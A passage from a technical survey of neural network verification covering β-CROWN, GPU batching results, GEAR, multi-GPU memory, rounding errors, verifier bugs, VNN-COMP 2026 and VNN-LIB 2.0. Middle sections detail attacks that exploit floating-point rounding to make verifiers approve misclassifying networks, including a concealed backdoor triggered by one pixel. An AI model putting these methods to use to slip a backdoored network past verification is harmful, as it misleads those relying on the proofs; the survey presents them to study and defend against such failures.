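Any lower bound on the right-hand side is also a lower bound on f in that subproblem. For the other side of the split, where h ≥ 0, the method subtracts βh. The code adds β to one entry of the coefficient matrix, or subtracts it, just after the backward pass goes through the ReLU. The rest of the pass is unchanged.

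In the example, the coefficient of h1 after the ReLU step is 0 and that of h2 is −1. Adding a multiplier for the first neuron gives

f ≥ βh1 − h2 = (β − 1)x ≥ −|β − 1|.

With β = 0, this is the CROWN bound of −1. Gradient steps raise β to 1, which raises the bound to 0 and completes the proof.

The verifier tunes the multipliers together with the slopes. A poor choice of either loosens the bound but keeps it valid, provided that every multiplier β is nonnegative. Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed intermediate bounds, the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as the linear program with all its split constraints. As with α-CROWN, tuning the intermediate bounds too can give a tighter bound than the linear program.

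When two splits contradict each other by a clear margin, the bound can grow without limit. Suppose that one neuron receives x, another receives x − 0.5, and the splits require x < 0 and x − 0.5 ≥ 0. With the same multiplier β for both, the added terms are

βx − β(x − 0.5) = 0.5β.

Raising β far enough makes the lower bound positive, so the verifier discards this empty subproblem. If a few rounds of tuning don't raise β enough, the verifier wastes time on the subproblem, but its answer remains sound.

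According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), which applies branch and bound to neural controllers, naive neuron splits may not tighten the bounds because of the missing constraints. The same kind of multiplier works for other linear constraints. According to Ecosyste.ms, auto_LiRPA added β-CROWN in July 2021 and a version for general cutting planes in September 2022. A cutting plane is an extra inequality that removes part of a relaxation without removing any real solution.

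### How much came from batching in *Fast and Complete*

Xu and colleagues tested three CIFAR-10 networks: Base (3,172 ReLU neurons), Wide (6,244) and Deep (3,756). Each property stated that the network would not change its answer to one particular wrong class. The verifier ran on a GTX 1080 Ti GPU and one CPU core, with a one-hour limit per property.

They also switched off batching and slope tuning separately. The table gives average times in seconds. The difficulty groups for Base reflect how long BaBSR took.

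| Verifier | Base, easy | Base, medium | Base, hard | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR, linear programs | 522 | 1,335 | 2,875 | 3,326 | 2,855 |
| Batches, untuned slopes | 587 | 1,470 | 3,014 | 3,457 | 2,999 |
| Tuned slopes, no batches | 94 | 362 | 1,384 | 737 | 287 |
| Tuned slopes and batches | 12 | 42 | 634 | 375 | 82 |

With batching but untuned slopes, the GPU verifier was slightly slower than BaBSR in every group, because splitting improved its loose bounds too slowly. With tuned slopes, batching made the verifier 2 to 9 times faster. Tuning the slopes made the batched verifier 5 to 50 times faster.

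These ratios understate some of the gains because the time limit caps the slower runs. Even the full verifier timed out on 13% of the hard properties, and those timeouts account for about 468 of its 634 seconds. The tuned bound is partly a software advance, since the verifier relied on auto_LiRPA to compute the gradients.

Another GPU method from around the same time replaced linear programs with Lagrangian decomposition instead of bound propagation. It solves the network layer by layer and adjusts multipliers until the layers' solutions match. It averaged 628 seconds on the hard Base properties. On Deep it took 230 seconds, almost three times as long as the method in *Fast and Complete*.

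### How much came from the multiplier

Wang and colleagues used the same three networks, with 100 properties for each, and ran batches of 1,024 subproblems on a newer GPU, the RTX 3090. The table gives the average time and the share of properties that timed out after an hour.

| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR, linear programs | 2,368 s, 36% | 2,871 s, 49% | 2,751 s, 39% |
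| *Fast and Complete* | 695 s, 17% | 496 s, 9% | 106 s, 1% |
| β-CROWN, one CPU core | 249 s, 4% | 178 s, 4% | 47 s, 0% |
| β-CROWN code with only slopes tuned, GPU | 164 s, 4% | 149 s, 4% | 8.6 s, 0% |
| β-CROWN, GPU | 118 s, 3% | 78 s, 2% | 5.7 s, 0% |

The last two rows isolate the effect of the multiplier, which made the verifier 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast. The first two rows show a larger gap on Base, where β-CROWN appears to be almost six times as fast as *Fast and Complete*. Those figures came from each verifier's own authors, and β-CROWN also had a faster GPU, a better rule for choosing neurons, more slopes to tune and better code.

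Timeouts obscure most of the GPU's advantage on Base, where it cut the average from 249 to 118 seconds. At an hour each, they account for 144 seconds of the CPU average and 108 seconds of the GPU average. For the properties that finished, the averages are about 110 seconds on the CPU and 10.5 seconds on the GPU. The same calculation gives 35 and 6.4 seconds for Wide, and Deep had no timeouts.

The GPU covered about 56 times as many branches per second on Base as the CPU core did, but it finished only one more property. Speed alone helps little on problems that need many splits, because each extra level of splits can double the number of subproblems, and a 56-fold speedup is then enough for fewer than six more levels.

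A verifier can also stop early and keep whatever it has proved. Wang and colleagues tested this on small, adversarially trained networks, using 200 images for each. The table gives the share of images proved robust.

| Network | CROWN | α-CROWN | Branch and bound, no β | Branch and bound with β | No attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 1.0% | 14.0% | 66.0% | 70.5% | 76.5% |
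| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 21.5% | 21.5% | 38.5% | 46.5% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 23.5% | 25.0% | 33.0% | 41.5% | 53.0% |

Splitting helped far more than slope tuning alone on all three networks. The multiplier then added 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points and reduced the average time per image, from 49 to 21 seconds on the MNIST network. A semidefinite relaxation, a much tighter but slower bound, proved 43.4% on that network and took more than 20 hours per image.

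### Control problems

Controllers for robots and vehicles often take only a few measurements as input, which makes input splitting practical. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* describes how α,β-CROWN processes tens of thousands of the resulting boxes at once.

One use is to prove that a controlled system is stable. A Lyapunov function V gives each state of the system a number, which is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If V decreases at every step, the system moves towards the target. The user builds one computational graph containing the controller, the system's equations and V, and the verifier checks that

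V(next state) − V(current state) < ε

for every state in a box. The small tolerance ε is necessary because V stays at zero once the system reaches the target.

The more variables there are, the less finely a given number of boxes can divide each variable's range. Sixteen rounds of halving give 65,536 boxes. In the tutorial's two-variable example, where each variable ranges from −2 to 2, that is enough for a grid of 256 by 256 boxes, each 1/64 wide. With 16 variables, it is only enough to halve each range once.

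The verifier can also search for the sequence of control actions that minimizes an objective. Gradient descent would find a good sequence quickly but wouldn't show whether a much better one exists. The lower bounds from branch and bound limit how much better any other sequence could be.

### GEAR and general nonlinear programs

*GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends this search to nonlinear programs, which minimise an objective subject to constraints. Its solver handles continuous variables with finite limits. It represents the objective and all the constraints as outputs of one graph and runs bound propagation on thousands of boxes at once.

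The constraints create a difficulty that is absent from ordinary robustness checks. Suppose the task is to minimise x between 0 and 1, subject to x ≥ ½. The answer is ½, but any box that contains 0 has a lower bound of 0 if the solver considers only the objective. More splitting never removes the box around 0. GEAR adds a multiple λ ≥ 0 of the constraint, much as β-CROWN does with a split. With λ = 1, the expression becomes

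x + (½ − x) = ½,

which is the correct lower bound for the whole range.

A solver also needs a point that satisfies every constraint, because it discards boxes by comparing their lower bounds with the objective value at the best such point found so far. GEAR searches for these points on the GPU too, starting from the points where its linear bounds are lowest.

Zhou and colleagues compared GEAR with six established global solvers on 505 problems, with a limit of 180 seconds each. GEAR solved 421, the commercial solver Gurobi 401 and the open-source solver SCIP 364. GEAR solved 16 problems that none of the six did, all with exponential, logarithmic or trigonometric terms. At least one of the six solved 22 problems that GEAR did not.

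GEAR bounds each box more loosely than a good linear program would, but it can process many more boxes. This approach works best for complicated formulas with few variables, and GEAR solved no problems with more than 1,000 variables. It also takes a few seconds to start, whereas the other solvers finish easy problems in hundredths of a second. It overtook Gurobi in the number of problems solved only after 35 seconds.

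Batched splitting explains less of GEAR's result than the comparison with verifiers might suggest, because GEAR solved 293 of its 421 problems without splitting. The other 128 needed a median of 318 boxes, and only five needed 100,000 or more.

Zhou and colleagues also built the solver in stages. Bound propagation with a verifier's usual attack solved none of the problems, partly because it kept no valid points. Preprocessing and CPU methods raised the number solved to 219. The GPU search for valid points added 50, constraint-aware bounds added 97, and better relaxations and splitting choices added the remaining 55.

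### Dividing a network between GPUs

GPU memory limits batch size. On a GPU with 24 GB, Wang and colleagues used batches of 4,096 subproblems for several small CIFAR-10 networks but only eight for a residual network. Memory is still limited in competitions, where the two GPU options Ladner and colleagues list for VNN-COMP 2026 have 16 GB and 24 GB.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two methods used to train large models to auto_LiRPA and α,β-CROWN, and tested both methods on two GPUs. The first, tensor parallelism, splits a layer's matrices between the GPUs. Each GPU does its share of the multiplication, and the GPUs then add their partial results. This halves the memory that the weights and coefficient matrices take up on each GPU.

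They measured this on a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, using a batch of 2,048. Peak memory fell from 26.8 GB on one GPU to 13.5 GB on each of two. The original computation already fit on one of their 48 GB GPUs, so the test shows the memory saving but doesn't show that the method can handle a network too large for one GPU.

The drawback in deeper networks is that exact intermediate bounds would require the GPUs to communicate at every step of every pass, so the implementation uses IBP for neurons inside the divided layers. The table shows the largest difference from ordinary CROWN bounds on networks from VNN-COMP.

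| Network | Divided pairs of layers | Change in lower bound | Change in upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256×2 | 1 | 0.00000006 | 0.00000006 |
| 256×4 | 2 | 5.64 | 3.98 |
| 256×6 | 3 | 792 | 750 |

The bounds remained sound in these tests, but an error of several hundred makes them useless for most robustness proofs.

The second method, fully sharded storage, divides only the stored weights among the GPUs. Before processing a layer, the GPUs exchange their parts so that each has the full matrix, then free it after finishing the layer. Every GPU performs the same arithmetic as before, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. The change took about 100 lines of code, compared with 500 for tensor parallelism.

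On networks with layers of 4,096 or 8,192 neurons, this reduced peak memory by 34% to 39%. The saving is smaller because each GPU still holds complete coefficient matrices. For d layers of width h on P GPUs, Vorobyov and Ilyushin estimate the peak number of stored values as

h²(d/P + 1 + C), compared with h²(d + C) on one GPU,

where C is the number of coefficient matrices in memory at the same time. Adding GPUs reduces only the d/P term. For four layers and two GPUs, the formula predicts a saving of about 12% to 20%, well below the measured 34%. They attribute the difference to memory overheads that the formula leaves out.

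### Slopes fill the memory

The first tests of sharded storage with branch and bound seemed to show a 27-fold memory advantage, but the two versions had done different amounts of work. The single-GPU version automatically enlarged its batches and removed subproblems during each round, while the sharded version had both features switched off. Vorobyov and Ilyushin added a setting that made both versions process the same subproblems, then measured memory again.

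| Network | Batch size | Peak on one GPU | Peak on each of two GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 256×6 | 512 | 211.7 MB | 215.7 MB |
| MNIST 256×6 | 4,096 | 1,537.3 MB | 1,541.4 MB |
| CIFAR-100 ResNet-med | 64 | 960 MB | 930 MB |

The advantage had disappeared. On the MNIST network, sharding slightly increased the memory use because the GPUs needed space to exchange weights.

The weights of this network take up only 1.5 MB, but the relaxation slopes take up about 1.5 GB because every subproblem needs its own. Judging by the two batch sizes, each additional subproblem takes about 0.37 MB, so a 24 GB GPU could hold roughly 65,000 subproblems of this very small network.

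Slopes can take up far more memory than weights even before any splitting. For a larger CIFAR-100 residual network, α-CROWN proved the property without branch and bound, but the slopes still took up more than 4 GB, compared with about 95 MB for the weights. Sharding again used slightly more memory on each GPU than the single-GPU version.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin therefore propose dividing the slopes between GPUs as a next step. Each GPU could instead take different subproblems, which would also divide the slopes, and keep its own copy of the comparatively small weights. *FocusBranch* already splits its work across several GPUs, using four in its main experiments.

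## Rounding errors and bugs in verifiers

A verifier's proof is right only if the bounding method is sound in exact arithmetic, the code implements it correctly, and rounding errors do not turn a negative lower bound into a positive one. A mathematical proof that the method is sound establishes only the first condition.

### How rounding can produce a false proof

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. The smallest such number above 1 is about 1.00000012, and the computer rounds each result to the nearest number it can store.

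Suppose that the last step of a bound computation adds four numbers:

−1 − 0.00000005 + 1 + 0.00000002 = −0.00000003.

Suppose also that this bound is exact, so the network misclassifies some permitted input by that margin. A program that adds from left to right first gets −1.00000005, which it rounds to −1. Adding 1 gives 0, and adding the last number gives a positive bound. The verifier then reports the false property as proved.

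The result depends on the order of the additions:

| Order | 32-bit result |
|---|---|
| left to right | +0.00000002 |
| (−1 − 0.00000005) + (1 + 0.00000002) | 0 |
| (−1 + 1) + (−0.00000005 + 0.00000002) | −0.00000003 |

A GPU divides a long sum among many threads and then combines their partial sums. The order of the additions can vary with the library, the hardware and the size of the matrices, so the same verifier may give different answers on different machines.

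### Attacking a verifier with ordinary networks

Errors this small matter only when a bound is very close to zero. Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for such cases in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns the network into a mixed-integer program and solves it with Gurobi. They ran small convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 with five PyTorch implementations of convolution, two on a CPU and three on a GPU.

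The attack has three steps:

1. Darken an image to the point where MIPVerify still proves it robust, but would fail if the brightness factor fell by another 0.0000001.
2. Raise the margin that the property requires until MIPVerify returns a counterexample. This is a permitted image with almost the lowest margin in the region.
3. Make random changes of up to 0.0000002 to patches of that image, and keep those that lower the margin, until the running network misclassifies it.

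The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, which combined 32 images from each dataset with five implementations. In 18 of the 82, the running network already misclassified the image from the second step. Winograd convolution, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the successes.

These results show that an attacker who controls only the input can find false proofs. They don't measure how often rounding affects an ordinary image, because the attack moves each image to the edge of what MIPVerify can prove.

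CROWN resisted this attack because its bounds are looser. It proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones, whereas MIPVerify proved every image in both sets robust. The gap between CROWN's bound and the true margin was far larger than the rounding error. Tuning and branch-and-bound both shrink that gap, so they remove some of this accidental protection.

### Networks built to deceive

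An attacker who designs the network can fool CROWN. Jia and Rinard built a network with two outputs, a neuron u and the constant 0.0000001. They set the biases so that u's input reaches zero somewhere in the region but never exceeds zero. In exact arithmetic u is always 0, so the constant is always the larger output, and CROWN proves this.

Because all the ReLUs before u are active throughout the region, a verifier can merge their layers by multiplying the weight matrices together. When the network runs, it computes one layer at a time and so rounds differently. For all five implementations, Jia and Rinard found inputs where rounding raised u above 0.0000001 and changed the answer. An attacker can enlarge the suspiciously small scores by multiplying them by ten million and spreading that factor over several layers.

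Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, produced a much larger error. At its maximum, the key neuron in their network computes

ω − ω + 1.

A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, so adding 1 to a number above 2^53 can leave it unchanged. When the network runs, it adds the 1 last, after the large numbers have cancelled, and gets 1. A solver that adds the 1 earlier can get 0 and so find only one class in an input range that contains two.

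Zombori and colleagues tried 8,500 combinations of ω and another weight. MIPVerify gave the wrong answer for every combination, whether it used Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK as its solver.

A weight of 2^54 is easy to notice, so they also replaced it with a product of weights in successive layers. The typical weight is about 6.5 with 20 layers and about 2.1 with 50. At ω = 2^54, at least 92% of these disguised networks still fooled MIPVerify with all three solvers, and at larger values of ω all of them did.

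This switch can also hide a backdoor. Zombori and colleagues describe attaching it to an MNIST classifier so that the switch responds when the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so the classifier behaves normally on the dataset and passes verification as before. Anyone who knows the trigger can make the classifier give any answer.

Adding tiny random changes to the weights defeats this attack, presumably because the two large terms no longer cancel. Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

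### Rounding-safe bounds

The rounding-safe intervals in ERAN and GPUPoly would prevent the false proof in the four-number example. As the verifier adds the numbers from left to right, the lower end of the interval goes from −1.00000012 to −0.00000012, then to about −0.0000001. The upper end finishes at 0.00000002. The interval contains the true value, and the verifier doesn't report a proof because the lower end is negative.

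However, an interval around the exact result may not contain the number the network computes when it runs. If the verifier adds −1 and 1 first, it gets a very narrow interval around −0.00000003. A network that adds the same numbers from left to right gets +0.00000002, which lies outside that interval.

Later attacks exploit this difference with a network that detects the order or precision of the arithmetic and swaps its classes only in an environment the attacker chose. A verifier can correctly bound the network's outputs under exact arithmetic and still approve a network that returns the wrong classes when deployed.

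To cover the running network as well, the bounds need an allowance for every possible order. When a program adds n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about

(n − 1) · 2⁻²⁴ · (sum of their absolute values).

The allowance is 0.00000036 for the four numbers and 0.00024 times the sum of the absolute values for a neuron with 4,096 inputs. These allowances build up from layer to layer.

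According to Müller and colleagues, GPUPoly's bounds cover all orders of execution and all rounding modes. But Jia and Rinard warn that such guarantees depend on a particular way of computing each layer. Switching to Winograd convolution or a 16-bit number format would invalidate them or require a new analysis. They recommend that developers state which implementations their guarantees cover.

### Other protections and their costs

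PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, is sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU, according to Ladner and colleagues. It can also use a GPU, and its developers chose a machine with a GPU for VNN-COMP 2026, so the guarantee may not cover all of its competition results.

Most GPU verifiers don't account for rounding errors. auto_LiRPA, α,β-CROWN and Luna use PyTorch's ordinary operations, which round to the nearest floating-point number, so their guarantees hold only up to rounding error.

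α,β-CROWN can run in 64-bit arithmetic, which reduces the relative error of one operation from about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to about 10⁻¹⁶. This would correct the four-number example. It also doubles memory use, so the 17 GB matrix from the earlier convolution example would need 34 GB, and many GPUs are much slower at 64-bit arithmetic.

Higher precision does not make a verifier sound either. Zombori and colleagues made solvers return wrong answers even though the solvers already used 64-bit numbers. In Jia and Rinard's experiments, Gurobi worked in 64-bit arithmetic while the networks ran in 32-bit, so the verifier's extra precision did not account for rounding in the network.

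Jia and Rinard consider three other remedies:

- **A safety margin.** A user could verify a network for ε = 0.1 and claim robustness only for 0.09999. This costs almost nothing, but nobody has shown that the margin exceeds the error, and an attacker can scale a network's scores to enlarge the error.
- **Exact fractions.** A solver could use rational numbers, but the bounds it starts from would have to be exact too. The result would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, which standard deep learning libraries don't offer.
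- **Quantised networks.** If all activations are multiples of s₀ and all weights are multiples of s₁, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of s₀s₁. As long as the rounding error is less than half of s₀s₁, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result.

For example, quantisation with s₀ = s₁ = 1/16 tolerates errors of up to about 0.002. The verifier and the running network then agree exactly, but the user has to train a network that works with such coarse values. Jia and Rinard note that researchers have studied training and verifying such networks much less.

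### Testing verifiers on problems with known answers

Ordinary bugs can cause far larger errors than rounding, and they are hard to detect when nobody knows the right answer. In VNN-COMP 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every property in a set of vision transformers, and no other tool found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

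*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) provides test problems for this situation. Each contains a known counterexample that attacks such as PGD don't find. Most verifiers start with an attack and stop if it succeeds, so an easily found counterexample would never test the bounding code.

Zhou and colleagues choose a random counterexample within the permitted region, and then train the network with two losses. One of them makes the network misclassify the chosen point:

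max(0, score of correct class − score of wrong class + λ).

This loss reaches zero once the wrong class leads by λ, because a larger lead would make the point easier for an attack to find. The second loss is ordinary adversarial training, which removes other counterexamples. The two goals conflict, and training on only the newest attack tended to undo earlier progress, so Zhou and colleagues also trained on attacks saved from recent epochs.

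They then ran a stronger attack and discarded every problem where it succeeded. The finished benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. It also includes ordinary problems so that developers can't assume every property is false. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, another complete verifier.

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every property in the SoundnessBench set was false, so any reported proof probably meant a bug. The 2026 set mixed true and false properties. SuperSimple, a baseline that runs a simple PGD attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN, found no counterexamples in the set's 60 problems, while α,β-CROWN, a stronger verifier, found 45.

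Another set, SAT ReLU, encodes logical formulas as networks. A network has a counterexample exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies its formula. The set's creator generated 50 satisfiable formulas and 50 unsatisfiable ones. The counterexamples in this set are easier to find, and most verifiers found nearly all of them.

### Comparing bounds with real executions

Developers can also test bounds without knowing whether a property is true. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, runs the network on sampled inputs and compares the resulting values with its computed bounds. A value outside its bounds proves that there is an error.

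The earlier network z = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) has a true maximum of 2. If a bug produced an upper bound of 1.9, about one random input in 39 would give an output above it, so 100 samples would reveal the bug 93% of the time. An image has thousands of inputs, and random samples rarely come close to the extremes, so the same test would miss much larger errors. Sampling could never detect a bug that lowered the usual bound of 3 to 2.2, because no input gives an output above 2.2.

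Once a developer has a failing case, a tool called DelBugV can shrink the network to a smaller one that still triggers the bug.

### Errors in VNN-COMP 2026

When competition tools give conflicting results, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. Earlier editions of the competition allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, which effectively enlarged the input region. One tool could then prove the original property while another refuted the relaxed version, and the organisers might have to accept both answers.

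Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026. The input must satisfy its limits exactly. The organisers then run the network on a CPU with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks in the ONNX format, and classify the result:

- If the outputs violate the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and refutes any tool that reported a proof.
- If they violate it only with an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool gets full points, but the counterexample can't refute a proof.
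- Otherwise, the answer is incorrect. It costs 150 points, compared with 10 for a correct answer.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that ONNX Runtime also rounds. In the four-number example, the verdict would depend on the order in which the runtime adds the numbers. Because the version is fixed, such verdicts are repeatable, but they may be wrong in exact arithmetic.

Eight of the 13 verifiers gave incorrect results or failed to supply a valid counterexample in the main track, which had 3,373 problems.

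| Verifier | Errors | Where they occurred | Known cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 sets | late bug that corrupted counterexamples |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 | not given |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP 54, three other sets 4 | not given |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU | not given |
| ACT | 10 | Dist Shift 7, ACAS Xu 3 | not given |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN | probably its unsound method |
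| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU | not given |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench | not given |

These counts mix false proofs with invalid counterexamples, which are much less dangerous because anyone can check them by running the network. At least two of ACT's three errors on ACAS Xu were probably invalid counterexamples. Other tools proved 139 of the 186 properties, and ACT correctly refuted 46 of the remaining 47, so there was only one false property it could have wrongly proved.

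The counts also miss false proofs that no other tool refuted. SobolBox samples inputs and reports a proof when the sampled outputs stay well away from a violation. Its developer calls these results unsound, yet the competition credited it with 204 proofs. On the cGAN set, it received credit for nine, more than any other tool.

ACT's result on the vision transformers calls for similar caution. ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and no tool found a counterexample. Marabou's perfect score on the same set in 2023 turned out to be unsound. ACT may be better at these problems. It received no penalty, but that is weak evidence that its proofs are sound, because the set's creators had already removed most properties that an attack could refute.

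### Proofs that someone else can check

One way to avoid relying on disagreement between tools is to prove that each bounding rule is sound. For the upper line on an unstable ReLU, the claim is that

ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l) whenever l ≤ y ≤ u and l < 0 < u.

If y ≤ 0, the left side is 0 and the right side is not negative. If y > 0, multiplying out reduces the inequality to y ≤ u, which is given. An automatic prover can check arguments like this, as it does for the soundness theorems in LeanDojo's TorchLean. Such a theorem covers the rule in exact arithmetic, so separate GPU code for the same rule can still contain bugs or rounding errors.

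A proof-producing verifier outputs evidence for each result, which a small independent program can check. For branch and bound, that evidence could be the tree of splits, plus the slopes and multipliers for each final subproblem. The checker confirms that the splits cover every case, then recomputes each bound, ideally with exact fractions.

The earlier β-CROWN example shows why checking is easier than searching. The verifier needed gradient steps to find β = 1 for the subproblem with h1 < 0 and h2 ≥ 0, but the checker only has to confirm that β is not negative and that h1 − h2 = 0.

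However, the evidence can be very large. We estimated earlier that a small MNIST network needs 0.37 MB per subproblem, so a proof with 100,000 subproblems would need about 37 GB for its slopes alone. The checker also has to confirm the intermediate bounds, which normally take most of the computation.

Zhou and colleagues point out that existing proof production works only with particular verifiers, so it can't test most others. VNN-COMP doesn't yet require proofs, but its organisers have made requiring them a long-term goal.

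## Verifier toolkits and what their competition results show

A bound propagator computes limits on a network's outputs. Verifier toolkits combine it with the other software needed to verify a property, which reads the network and the property, searches for counterexamples, splits undecided problems and tracks those that remain. Most current toolkits use linear bounds, zonotopes or star sets to compute the limits.

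### Toolkits that use linear bounds

α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, gets its linear bounds from auto_LiRPA. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the team's description, which lists several additions to α-CROWN and β-CROWN. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS supply cutting planes, and BICCOS infers its cuts from the branch-and-bound search. GenBaB splits activation functions other than ReLU. For small networks, the verifier can also pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver along with α-CROWN's intermediate bounds, much as ERAN did.

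In 2025, the team added a method called Clip-and-Verify, which discards the part of a subproblem that a bound has already settled. Consider again the earlier network z = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) and the property z ≤ 2.5. CROWN's upper bound of x1 + 2 proves the property wherever x1 ≤ 0.5, so only the strip with x1 between 0.5 and 1 remains. On that strip, both ReLU inputs lie between −0.5 and 2, and the new upper bound is 1.6x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. The proof takes two bound computations, whereas halving the box took five. The team reports in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that clipping can more than halve both the problem size and the running time when verifying Lyapunov functions.

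NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, takes its search method from SAT solvers, which look for true-or-false assignments that satisfy a logical formula. It uses a true-or-false variable for whether each ReLU input is positive, and an abstraction of the network to rule out combinations of these values. When it finds an impossible combination, it adds a clause that prevents the search from trying that combination again. In the earlier network, where h1 and h2 both equal x, one such clause would be that h1 < 0 and h2 > 0 cannot both hold.

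Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, reimplements DeepPoly, α-CROWN and β-CROWN in JAX, a Python library for numerical computing on GPUs. Bright lets researchers plug in their own splitting rules, but so far it supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU activations.

### Toolkits that use zonotopes and star sets

PyRAT, a verifier from CEA-List, uses several kinds of zonotope. On small networks it splits the input region, and on larger ReLU networks it splits neurons and runs on a GPU. CORA, a MATLAB toolkit from the Technical University of Munich, sends batches of zonotopes through the network on a GPU. It splits inputs and neurons at the same time and repeatedly shrinks the region that could still contain unsafe inputs.

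NNV, from Vanderbilt University, is also written in MATLAB but mostly uses star sets. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define a star set as all the points

x = c + a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ, where Pa ≤ q.

Here c is the centre, the v's are directions, and the matrix P and vector q impose linear constraints on the coefficients a. A zonotope is the special case where the only constraint is that each coefficient lies between −1 and 1.

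The additional constraints let a star set keep all three lines around an unstable ReLU. In the example, this gives a range of 0 to 3 for z, while DeepZ's zonotope gave −1 to 3. But finding the limits of a star set generally requires solving a linear program, which makes star sets slow on large networks.

In the competition, NNV first runs the network on sampled inputs to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it tries a loose star-set approximation, then a tighter one, and finally exact analysis where possible. It also has a sampling method that uses a statistical technique called conformal prediction and gives only probabilistic guarantees. This method was the only part of NNV that used a GPU. The same group has written a Python successor, n2v, which works with PyTorch and solves its linear programs in batches.

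NNV covers an unusually wide range of problems, including graph networks, video classifiers and perturbed weights. Tumlin and colleagues tested the weight analysis on 100 MNIST images, changing the weights of one layer by up to 0.2% of their range, which is about the rounding error from storing weights in 8 bits. NNV proved that 69 classifications stayed correct, while an earlier method proved this for 13.

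Marabou is best known for producing proofs, and it does not appear in the competition results for 2025 or 2026. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built an independent checker for its proofs. The checker relies on Farkas' lemma, which states that when linear constraints contradict each other, some weighted sum of them is plainly false. For example, the splits x < 0 and x − 0.5 ≥ 0 contradict each other, and rewriting the first as −x > 0 and adding it to the second gives −0.5 > 0. The weights play the same role as β-CROWN's multipliers, but the checker only has to add up the weighted constraints. Once Luna is connected, Marabou will also be able to use α-CROWN's bounds.

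### ONNX and VNN-LIB

To compare these tools on the same problems, the competition uses common file formats, ONNX for networks and VNN-LIB for properties. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample to the property, not the property itself. If the verifier shows that no input satisfies this description, it returns "unsat" and the property holds. If it finds such an input, it returns "sat" along with the input.

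Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, note that the field's main priority so far has been efficient algorithms and tools. The specification format had fallen behind. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, list four weaknesses of version 1.0:

- It had no formal grammar, so developers wrote their own parsers, which accepted slightly different files.
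- It allowed only one network with one input and one output.
- It did not let users specify number types, such as 32-bit floating point.
- It did not define the exact mathematical problem that a file represented.

After a line with the version number, a VNN-LIB 2.0 file declares the networks and then lists the constraints. For the property z ≤ 2.5, the rest of the file could read:

```
(declare-network f
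  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] -1.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -1.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (> Y[0] 2.5))
```

The user pairs the name f with an ONNX model when starting the verifier. The file contains neither the network's weights nor the name of its ONNX file, so the same query still works after someone exports the model again.

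Version 2.0 can also express properties that compare two runs of a network. To check that an output never falls when an input rises, the user declares f and a second network marked "equal-to f", then asks for a case where the second network has a larger input but a smaller output. Under version 1.0, users had to merge two copies into one ONNX model. The merged model gave the verifier no indication that bounds computed for one copy might also apply to the other, and it wasn't the model anyone would deploy. Another marker, "isomorphic-to", is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a model before and after retraining. Version 2.0 also lets users constrain hidden layers.

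ONNX has no formal definition of what each operation computes. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for part of the format, but it had announced no release date by 2026. Instead of waiting for it, Roy and colleagues list what VNN-LIB needs from any network format, including its number types and the function each model computes. A new ONNX release then requires only a new set of these definitions. Roy and colleagues also checked the whole VNN-LIB standard for consistency in the proof assistant Agda.

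They also show how to define the same queries over real numbers, which makes it explicit when a verifier ignores rounding.

Developers adopted VNN-LIB 2.0 quickly. All 24 regular benchmark sets in VNN-COMP 2026 included files in the new format, and four of the six extended-track sets came only in that format. The problems in those four sets are still new. For example, only four of the 13 tools have results for the set that compares pairs of ACAS Xu networks with the same structure.

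### VNN-COMP from 2020 to 2026

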